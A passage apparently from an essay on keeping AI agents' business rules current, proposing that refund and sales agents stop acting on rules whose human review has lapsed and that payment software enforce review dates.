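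A missed review therefore needs a consequence that doesn't depend on another reminder. In the shop's record, the agents stop deciding refund cases after 14 days. If the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month and each takes staff five minutes, they will spend about 83 extra hours a month on them, which would give the manager's colleagues a strong reason to ask for the ten-minute review.

That pressure could also encourage the manager to click "confirmed" without checking. The form could instead ask the manager to enter the current refund window without showing the stored value. If the manager types "21" and the record contains "14", the software has found a conflict. This won't help if the manager has forgotten the change, so somebody should occasionally compare a sample of confirmed rules with the decisions they are based on.

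As with expiry dates, the consequence of leaving a rule unconfirmed should depend on the harm the rule could cause if it is outdated. For example, if a safety recall list is unconfirmed, the agent should immediately stop selling the affected products.

A warning beside the text is a weaker consequence, because people and models can ignore it, as officials reportedly did before the strike on Minab. For serious risks, the software that pays the refund or completes the sale should check the review date and stop if the date has passed.
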